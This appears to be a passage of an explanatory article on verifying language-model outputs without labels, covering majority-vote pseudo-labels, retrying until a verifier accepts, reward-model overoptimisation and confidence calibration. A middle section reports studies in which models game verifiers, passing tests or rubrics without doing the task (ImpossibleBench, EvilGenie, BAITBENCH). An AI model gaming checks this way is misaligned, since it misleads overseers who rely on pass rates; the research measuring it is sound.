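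Stopping training in time would prevent some of the damage, but choosing the best moment requires labels. Ye and colleagues used a labelled validation set to pick the best version of each method that later collapsed, so their main comparison understates the damage an operator without labels would face. That operator can still count the different answers the model gives across unrelated questions. A sharp fall in that count is a warning that the model may be collapsing towards answering "1" to everything. The count wouldn't detect a model that had settled on a different wrong answer to each question.

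### Learning only from clear majorities

A system can apply an acceptance threshold to its pseudo-labels and skip questions on which the vote is close. This matters because a common training method gives weak majorities extra influence. It divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of the rewards, so that if a share $f$ of responses match the majority, each of them gets a weight of

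$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

A response in the largest group gets a weight of 0.33 if that group has 90% of the votes and 3 if it has only 10%.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, accept the top answer as a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 samples, the top answer needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least 5. If it fails either test, the system treats no answer as correct. The system can still penalise answers that got less than 12.5% of the votes and that the model wrote with above-average uncertainty, since rare, uncertain answers are usually wrong.

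With 32 samples per question, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME25 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. Averaged across five question sets, accuracy was 49.3% with this method and 41.6% with ordinary training. Most of the difference in averages came from Minerva, a set of science and maths problems on which ordinary training broke down after peaking at 14.5%, while this method reached 41.6%.

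The method's vote thresholds and penalties depend on each other. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored 8.4% on AIME25. It scored 3.9% without the vote thresholds and 1.2% without the penalties, below the 2.6% from ordinary training. A strict threshold alone seems to have left the model too little to learn from. These differences are small in absolute terms, because each AIME25 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

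The thresholds can also be too strict. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse with the new method than with ordinary training (29.5% against 31.6%). Yan and colleagues suggest that correct answers to these problems often differ in rounding or form, which splits the vote. No vote threshold stops a mistake that the model makes consistently, so a model that answers "1" to everything passes both tests with 100% of the votes.

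### Checking answers before the vote

Outside evidence can overturn a popular wrong answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program. The system runs the program and compares the result with the solution's answer. In the most successful version, a solution that passes this check counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer and none of them passes, while three give the correct answer and two of those pass. The correct answer then wins by 11 votes to 6.

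This method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of maths problems. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 problems, where accuracy was 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for majority voting. When the second model checked answers without running code, accuracy was 18.3%, so both the second model's check and the code helped.

The check was right about only 73% of that model's solutions, because the program may not match the reasoning it is meant to test. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding those that failed, which would have lost many correct ones. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the pseudo-labels were less stable than with a plain vote.

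The method did best on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, where a program called a solver can check a solution against the rules. A small Qwen model started with 52.1% accuracy. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with the solver instead raised it to 78.5%.

A learned scoring model is a poor replacement for this kind of check. When Ye and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base using models trained to score reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 40 steps.

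### Judging steps by what happened next

AI agents that use websites or phone apps get another kind of outside evidence from the results of their actions. If an agent submits an order form and the page shows an error for a missing address, that is evidence that the step failed, even if the agent was confident beforehand.

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to improve confidence estimates without training the model. When an agent finishes a task, a language model reviews the record and labels each action as productive or unproductive. The system stores the label with the action, the situation, the feedback that followed and the confidence that a critic, another language model, had given the action in advance. Before a new action, the system shows the critic similar past actions of both kinds, and the critic estimates the chance that the new action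 will help.

In tests on four sets of tasks with three critics, the method had the best or joint-best calibration and discrimination in all 12 combinations, as measured against labels from fixed rules. Its calibration error was up to 53.8% lower than that of the best alternative that also required no training.

The stored labels are still pseudo-labels, and a wrong one can mislead the critic about later actions. Feedback corrects only the mistakes it reveals. For example, an agent that emails the wrong customer may receive only a notice that the message was sent.

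## What happens when a system keeps trying until the verifier accepts?

A system can accept many more errors without learning anything. It only has to generate a new answer each time the verifier rejects one. Suppose a verifier has a false-accept rate of 5%, and the system keeps attempting a problem it can't solve. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes within $k$ attempts is

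$$1-(1-0.05)^k.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent across attempts. If every attempt is wrong, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. An operator who had tested the verifier only on single answers would have thought it fairly strict.

The 92% figure comes from assuming that every unsolvable problem has the same false-accept rate. Suppose instead that the tests accept any answer on one in twenty of these problems and reject every wrong answer on the rest. The average false-accept rate is still 5% after one attempt, but it is also 5% after fifty. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these cases.

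### Why the errors collect on the hardest problems

Suppose a system works on 1,000 problems. On 700 of them, each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct, and on the other 300 the system is always wrong. The verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system stops once an answer passes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error among accepted |
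|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 19 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 690 | 33 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 696 | 72 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 696 | 124 | 15.1% |
| 50 | 696 | 281 | 28.7% |

The second attempt adds 60 correct answers. Going from 5 attempts to 50 adds no correct answers and 209 wrong ones.

The verifier is no worse on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. For a single problem, let $g$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and $b$ the chance that it is wrong and passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a paper on the cost of checking agents' work, shows that the first accepted answer is wrong with probability

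$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(1-g-b)^{j-1}\,b = \frac{b}{g+b}.$$

In the example, this is about 0.6% for the solvable problems and 100% for the others. Retrying changes neither figure, but the verifier accepts an answer to the solvable problems after an attempt or two, so nearly all later attempts are on problems where any pass is an error.

### Measurements of repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early account of this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and at least 50 for each task in MBPP, a similar set. They used the original tests as the verifier, and much longer hidden test suites to check which of the passing programs were correct.

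Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

The researchers then scored each accepted program as 1 if it was correct and gave it a penalty if it was wrong. Tasks with no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

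The paper explains the result with a model that divides tasks into two types. In its figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has an 87% chance of success. The rest are hard, and each attempt has a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens at each attempt if the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

| Attempt | Chance the task is easy | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
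|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2nd | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3rd | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

After one rejection, the task is probably hard. From the third attempt on, a program that the verifier accepts is more likely to be wrong than right.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked this pattern with human graders. Qwen3-8B answered each maths problem up to eight times, and the verifier compared only the final answers with a reference answer. Three mathematicians graded 100 passing solutions from each of three groups, defined by how many attempts the model needed to pass, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% wrong when the model first passed within two attempts, 35% when it first passed on the third or fourth, and 49% when it first passed on the fifth to eighth. Because the verifier didn't check the reasoning,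 many of the wrong solutions probably reached the expected answer through faulty steps. Two language models that graded larger samples found far fewer errors, but the share they judged wrong also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

The right threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the system gets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this with an agent that fixes real software bugs and a language model that scores its patches. With one attempt per bug, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other patch to use when the verifier rejected a correct one. A planning method based on a labelled trial used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter threshold for four or more.

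Some systems generate a fixed number of answers and submit the one with the highest score. As that number grows, their accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all answers above a threshold. In the same study, choosing answers by Weaver's combined score was 86–93% accurate on a set of maths problems, compared with about 81% for accepting answers that language-model judges passed. On a set of hard science questions, it was about 43% accurate, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

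### Stopping a search that adapts to its verifier

Many systems show the generator the verifier's score or comments before the next attempt. Later attempts may then score higher because they are better or because they are tailored to the verifier. A score of 0.9 in round 30 can therefore be weaker evidence of quality than the same score in round 1.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, compare each score only with scores from the same round of earlier runs. These earlier runs have ground-truth labels for every proposal. At round $t$, the method has four steps:

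1. It finds the $n$ past runs whose proposal at round $t$ was wrong.
2. It estimates $L$, how many times likelier a given score is for a correct proposal than for a wrong one at that round. It can also use the scores from the last few rounds.
3. It calculates an evidence value, called an e-value, for the new proposal:

$$E_t = (n+1)\,\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{new}}+L_1+\dots+L_n}.$$

4. It accepts the proposal if the e-value is high enough.

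If the new proposal is wrong, it is one more wrong proposal among $n+1$, and its e-value is at most 1 on average. A high e-value is therefore evidence that the proposal is correct, like the bettor's growing wealth in Conformal Selective Acting. For example, if the $L$ values of 199 wrong proposals add up to 90 and the new proposal has an $L$ of 10, its e-value is 200 × 10 / 100 = 20.

The required e-value accounts for the number of chances the generator gets. With a target of 10% and 50 equally weighted rounds, a single proposal needs an e-value of 500. If five proposals have strong evidence, each needs an e-value of only 100. These requirements are often stricter than necessary, so the system uses a second set of labelled runs to determine how far it can relax them.

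This calibration needed a new technique because standard methods assume that a looser setting never lowers the error. Here, a looser setting can lower the error on a particular run by stopping the search before the bad proposals appear.

The guarantee is that, averaged over runs, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong when the search stops is at most the target. It holds no matter how the generator adapts within a run, but it counts a run that accepts nothing as zero error. If the search stops at the first acceptance, the target therefore limits the share of all runs that end in a wrong acceptance. With a 10% target, if only a fifth of runs accept anything, up to half of the accepted proposals could be wrong.

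Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method on a simulation in which the region the verifier scored highest moved away from the correct one over 50 rounds. They used 100 labelled runs to calculate e-values and 500 to relax the requirements. With a target error of 10%, the average error was 8.2%.

They also tested it on protein design, using two generators that each adapted to a fast scoring program for 30 rounds. AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor, supplied the labels. Each generator needed 299 labelled runs, or about 9,000 labelled proposals. The error rose with the target, as intended, and changed little whether the search stopped after 1, 5 or 10 accepted designs. Since the labels were themselves predictions, this guarantee covers only agreement with AlphaFold 3, and laboratory tests of the proteins could give different results.

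The method needs no labels during a new run, but it relies on earlier labelled runs and assumes that new runs resemble them, which is an acknowledged limitation. An operator who retrains the generator would need a new set of labelled runs.

### Training against a verifier

Training takes this adaptation further by changing the model itself. When more training raises the verifier's score but lowers true quality, researchers call it overoptimisation. Verifier gaming, or reward hacking, is the broader problem of optimisation or selection that raises the pass rate without raising correctness.

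Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in a simulated setting where a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges (described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). The gold score first rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

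$$\text{gold score} = d\,(A - B\log d),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's outputs have changed. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{A/B-1}$ and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The 2024 paper found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

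More recent experiments measure gaming when the verifier is a language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. One model decided whether each answer met a list of criteria, and its decisions set the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same criteria, but its decisions did not affect the training.

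Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly started to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training verifier | Subject | Share of new credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
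| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. That figure did little to predict what would happen once a model trained against GPT-4o-mini. The stronger verifier reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

Other studies measure how often existing models pass tests without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the task, so any pass is a sign of cheating. Leading models frequently passed, and stronger models generally did so more often. *EvilGenie* (2025) used programming problems that models could solve honestly. All three commercial coding agents it tested gamed some of the tests, mostly on ambiguous problems, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones did so less often.

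These results may be compatible. A more capable model can solve more ordinary problems honestly, but that doesn't help when no honest solution can pass. *EvilGenie* also cautions that gaming may have moved to harder problems that the benchmark doesn't include.

Rates can be much higher when a shortcut is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and 57.1% of the judges' decisions classified the final solution as gaming. This rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across the task types described. An instruction to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

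These rates depend on what researchers count. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures gaming only among programs that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear honest. It also notes that a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may just contain a bug. For an operator setting a threshold, gamed and buggy programs are both wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

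### Why gaming looks like improvement

A model's accuracy can fall while its pass rate rises. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, but the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. If the verifier passes every correct answer, the model's accuracy falls from 54% to 45%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. With $v$ for the pass rate and $q$ for the share of passes that are wrong, correctness is $v(1-q)$. It falls when

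$$v\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dv}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of passing answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. In a small simulation, the outcome depended on the share of passing answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, the pass rate and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

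They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only part of each answer. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that would pass and wrong answers that would fail. After 20 rounds of training against the verifier, 99.4% of its answers to test questions passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

A threshold set to keep failures below 5% would have accepted all of these answers, about 98% of which were wrong. A threshold tuned on pass rates becomes more permissive as the model learns to pass the verifier.

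More detailed records wouldn't show whether the verifier had accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, including every answer, verdict and model parameter, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. The reasoning is the same as in the tax law example. They also prove that no adjustment based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

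### Keeping a second verifier out of training

A verifier not used in training or selection can reveal gaming that the training verifier misses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the held-out panel's scores levelled off while the training reward kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

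The second verifier must make different mistakes from the first. The panel used the same criteria as the training verifier, so it couldn't detect problems that the criteria left out. Even after training with the stronger verifier, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

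A second verifier also becomes less independent each time an operator uses it to choose something. If an operator saves 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest panel score, part of that score may come from the panel's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second verifier. They had the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Across four training runs, changes in the gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Like the panel, it measures progress only on the written criteria.

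### Limiting the number of attempts

Capping the number of attempts limits false acceptances on problems the system can't solve. If the false-accept rate is 5% on every attempt, a cap of four keeps the chance of accepting a wrong answer on such a problem below 20%. To keep that chance at 5% over 50 attempts, the operator would need a threshold strict enough to lower the false-accept rate to about 0.1%.

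The cap works only if the system gives no answer when it runs out of attempts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* also considers a system that submits its last attempt even if the verifier rejected it. In the example with 1,000 problems, that system would submit a wrong answer to all 300 unsolvable problems, whatever the cap.

A cap on attempts also loses correct answers to problems that are hard but solvable, and finding the best balance requires labels. The loss may matter little when the answers are used for training. Rao and colleagues compared 2 and 16 attempts per problem when collecting training examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sixteen attempts produced three times as many examples, but the trained model's average score on maths tests was slightly lower (20.7% against 21.7%).

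### Recalibrating after each model update

A cap or threshold that suits one model may not suit another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured how often HumanEval's original tests passed wrong programs from 17 models. The false-accept rate was strongly correlated with the models' ability, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong. If a weak model is right on 10% of tasks and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right on 90% of tasks and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

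However, on a problem that neither model can solve, the strong model is much more likely to get a wrong program accepted. If those false-accept rates applied equally to every task, the strong model would have an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong program accepted within five attempts, compared with 7% for the weak model. An operator who switches to a better model may therefore need to allow fewer retries.

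An operator can correct for a stronger model by resetting the threshold with ground-truth labels, as with the 19 scoring models described earlier. A test suite that only passes or fails programs has no threshold to reset, so the operator has to add tests, lower the cap or use another check.

Labels can also correct the training itself. Moya and colleagues repeated their digit experiment, this time auditing some of the accepted answers to check whether they were correct. They used the errors they found to make similar ones less likely, while adjusting each update so that it wouldn't slow the growth in the pass rate. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on test questions from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The experiment used a small model and an artificial task with one repeated kind of error. The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover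 every kind of accepted error the model produces, which would be much harder in ordinary use.

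## When have label-free signals matched true correctness?

Checking whether a label-free signal tracks correctness requires labels, so researchers test these signals on labeled answers. Proof checkers are designed so that a pass is close to conclusive. At the other extreme, some models have been more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones.

### Proof checkers

Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most widely adopted proof checker. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a problem of trust that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

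The operator doesn't need to trust whoever wrote a Lean proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in slides that users have to trust only a small core program, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. He gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who had ChatGPT write the Lean proof after they resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems, together with Lean versions of the results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems its model had failed to solve. This omission would matter a great deal with most verifiers, because more attempts produce more false passes. If the checker is sound, though, failures on other problems don't make an accepted proof less reliable, and the omission hides only the share of attempted problems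 that the model solved.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question. De Moura's slides define an odd number as one of the form 2k + 1, then set out to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. If someone wrote 2k by mistake, Lean would still accept a proof, but the proof would be about even numbers.

Such mistakes can be more common among accepted proofs than among all formal statements, because a wrong statement may be easier to prove. Suppose 5 of 100 statements are wrong, and a model can prove 80% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the right ones. It proves 4 wrong statements and 19 right ones, so 17% of the accepted proofs are of wrong statements. The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes the statement and the proof. An operator can reduce it by having a mathematician approve the statement and its definitions before the proof search begins,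 since these are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Test suites

If a bug affects a share $f$ of inputs and a test suite contains $n$ randomly chosen ones, the buggy program passes with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

A bug that affects 1% of inputs would survive 20 tests 82% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time.

Programmers usually test cases they expect to cause trouble rather than choosing tests at random. This catches common bugs sooner but can miss a whole category of input, such as empty files. More tests of the kinds already covered won't fix this. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may overlook the same category in both.

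How strongly a pass indicates correctness also depends on which model wrote the program. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's, so a pass multiplied the odds of correctness by up to 67 for Vicuna-7B but by only about 3 for GPT-4o.

### Checks against a database

Language models often give wrong values for little-known chemicals. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, 2026) built a verifier that extracts specific claims from a model's answer, such as a compound's formula, and compares them with scientific databases. They tested it on 528 questions with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

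The verifier's trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. On 958 items with both a trust score and a confidence stated by the model, the trust score had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for stated confidence. The models stated 87% confidence on average, and 83% of their claims were correct.

Labels improved the trust score further. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers, lowered the score's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.060 on a separate set of 484 items.

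This comparison favours the trust score because the researchers took their answer key from the same databases the verifier used. If a database entry was wrong, the verifier and the answer key would usually share the mistake.

The study also compared the database check with three label-free alternatives on the same answers. One used another language model as a judge. The other two used eight samples from the original model. One flagged answers when few samples agreed, and the other measured semantic entropy, which is how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Each cell shows the share of wrong values that the method flagged, then the share of its flags that were right.

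| Method | Chemical formula | Formation energy | Crystal symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 92%, 51% | 31%, 55% | 69%, 20% |
| Second model | 71%, 86% | 53%, 53% | 38%, 67% |
| Disagreement among samples | 85%, 40% | 67%, 36% | 17%, 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 93%, 31% | 57%, 51% | 20%, 27% |

About 22% of the formulas were wrong. These figures imply that accepting only unflagged formulas would lower the error rate to about 3% with the database check and 8% with the second model. But the database check would accept about 61% of the formulas, compared with 82% for the second model.

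For formation energies, the database check was the weakest of the four at finding errors. The error rate would fall only from 31% to about 26%, compared with 21% for the second model. The databases contained the right values, but the software often failed to detect wrong values in the model's text.

An answer without a flag may be one that the verifier couldn't read. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested separately, got half of its formulas wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of the errors because the model wrote formulas with subscript characters that the software didn't recognise. An operator should count such answers as unchecked, not as passes.

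Outside evidence can also be the wrong standard. The verifier first flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct experimental measurements. The database used for comparison contained calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than measured ones.

A correct fact doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On 52 tasks that used a checked fact to reach a final answer, correcting only the facts left accuracy almost unchanged (83% before, 80% after). Accuracy rose to 90% when the system also checked the quantity calculated from those facts. As with formal proofs, the verifier has to check the claim that the user relies on.

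### Asking the same model again

A model can judge its own answers without a database, but the usefulness of these judgments varies greatly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as the score. It compared this with two scores from the original answer, the average and the sum of its words' log-probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

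| Model | Science: average | Science: asked again | Science: sum | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: asked again | Misconceptions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
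| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Asking again gave the best ranking for Qwen-7B, Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B on the science questions. The sum did better than asking again for all five models on the questions about popular misconceptions, and it required no second pass.

The difference is large at a strict threshold. With an error limit of 10%, asking again would let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the science questions, compared with 33% for the sum. On the misconception questions, asking again would let it answer 0.3%, compared with 12% for the sum. The researchers used labels to find these thresholds, which an operator without labels couldn't do.

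An AUROC of 0.363 means TinyLlama usually gave higher scores to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. Raising the threshold would tend to make the accepted answers worse. Reversing the score would help, but the operator would need labels to know it was backwards.

The wording of the second question can also matter. On the misconception questions, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when the prompt described the task as auditing an answer. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen-7B.

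Misconceptions that persist on rechecking may explain the gap between the two sets, but the questions also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Confidence from the base model

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. The later stage, called post-training, often makes a model overconfident. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, corrected for this by having the base model score the post-trained model's answers. If an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has $T$ words or parts of words, its confidence is

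$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the average probability that the base model gives to each one after reading everything before it. A faster version trains a simple linear map from the post-trained model's internal state to the base model's, so it doesn't need to run the full base model on each answer.

BaseCal lowered calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best label-free alternatives. The table averages results across three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

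| Question set | Model's own word probabilities | BaseCal | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

It did about as well as temperature scaling on TriviaQA and better on MMLU. On the other three sets, its calibration error was two to three times as high. Larger models did better on TriviaQA, where the error fell from 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.04 for Qwen2.5 72B.

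These results are weaker evidence that BaseCal helps choose which answers to accept. On TriviaQA, answers above any given threshold were more accurate with the faster version of BaseCal than with the model's own confidence. But BaseCal lowers overconfident scores, so fewer answers clear the same threshold. A fair test of ranking would compare the two methods when they accept the same share of answers.

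Tan and colleagues didn't test complex reasoning, and the method seems to fail on reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues had base models score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models. Averaged over five question sets, the AUROC was between 0.344 and 0.507 for each reasoning model, whether or not the base model saw the reasoning. Agreement across 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.808 to 0.852.

Base-model confidence could also be far too low. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Qwen3 models were right about 91% of the time, but the calibration error was 0.807 when the base models scored only the final answers. The base models must therefore have given very low probabilities to mostly correct answers, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected most of them.

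Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are unlike the text that base models learned from. Both studies used TriviaQA and WebQuestions, so a difference in questions can't fully explain the conflict. But they used different models and prompts, and neither isolated the effect of reasoning.

### Semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, the system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the entropy is

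$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten samples agree in meaning and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. A system that uses it accepts answers with low entropy.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.826 on trivia, 0.760 on biomedical questions and 0.702 on a harder medical set. On trivia, the AUROC ranged from 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B.

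The method can't separate answers that all have zero entropy. Qwen3 4B gave many such answers to the trivia questions, some of them wrong. If 10% of a model's zero-entropy answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold leaves an error rate of 10%.

Phillips and colleagues used labelled answers to set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, then measured the error on new answers. With semantic entropy, the actual error differed from the target by an average of 8 percentage points on trivia, 11 on the biomedical questions and 41 on the harder medical set. The last figure is high partly because the researchers recorded the model's overall error rate, which was 77% to 83% on that set, when the system accepted nothing.

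One attempt to improve on semantic entropy combined it with a probe that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. The probe was trained on about 700 labelled answers per model and question set. The combination raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 for Qwen3 4B on trivia, but across all 12 combinations of models and question sets, the AUROC rose in five and fell in seven. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between the target error and the actual error also grew in seven of the 12, so adding labels did not guarantee a better ranking or a more accurate threshold.

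### A score that no threshold could rescue

In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) tested a system that automatically examines copies of computer memory for signs of malware and refers uncertain cases to an analyst. Of the 43 copies they had, 25 were labeled "infected" and 18 "clean".

The system's main score had an AUROC of 0.578, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.20). Scores for snapshots labelled clean and infected overlapped across almost the whole range, with medians of 0.585 and 0.625 respectively. Several snapshots labelled clean scored above 0.9, and one labelled infected scored 0.009.

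The system classified 41 snapshots and matched the label on 22 (54%). Calling all 41 infected would have matched 61%. Moving the threshold would trade missed infections for false alarms without separating infected from uninfected snapshots.

The results would be even worse on ordinary computers, where infections are rare. The researchers calculate that if 1% of machines were infected, the system would raise about 70 false alarms for each real infection it found.

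A second version of the system combined several scores and sent 42 of the 43 snapshots to an analyst. When the researchers switched off the rules that detect uncertainty, it still sent 41, because nearly all the combined scores fell in the middle band. It did not decide the other two either.

Label errors may partly explain the low AUROC of 0.578. The people who built the collection report that they took the clean snapshots before infection and inspected them manually, but they record no independent check that the machines were free of suspicious activity. A separate set of simple rules found suspicious signs in all 18 clean snapshots, although legitimate security software can produce the same signs. If a share $f$ of the clean snapshots were really infected, a perfect detector that gave all infected machines similar scores would have an AUROC of $1-f/2$ against these labels. Such a detector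 would have an AUROC of 0.578 only if about 15 of the 18 were infected.

Bad labels can also inflate a score. In another public collection of memory data, a single feature related to the computer's general activity separated the infected and clean groups with an AUROC of 0.997. The feature may reflect how the collection's creators set up their machines, in which case it would be of little use elsewhere.

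### Conditions for success

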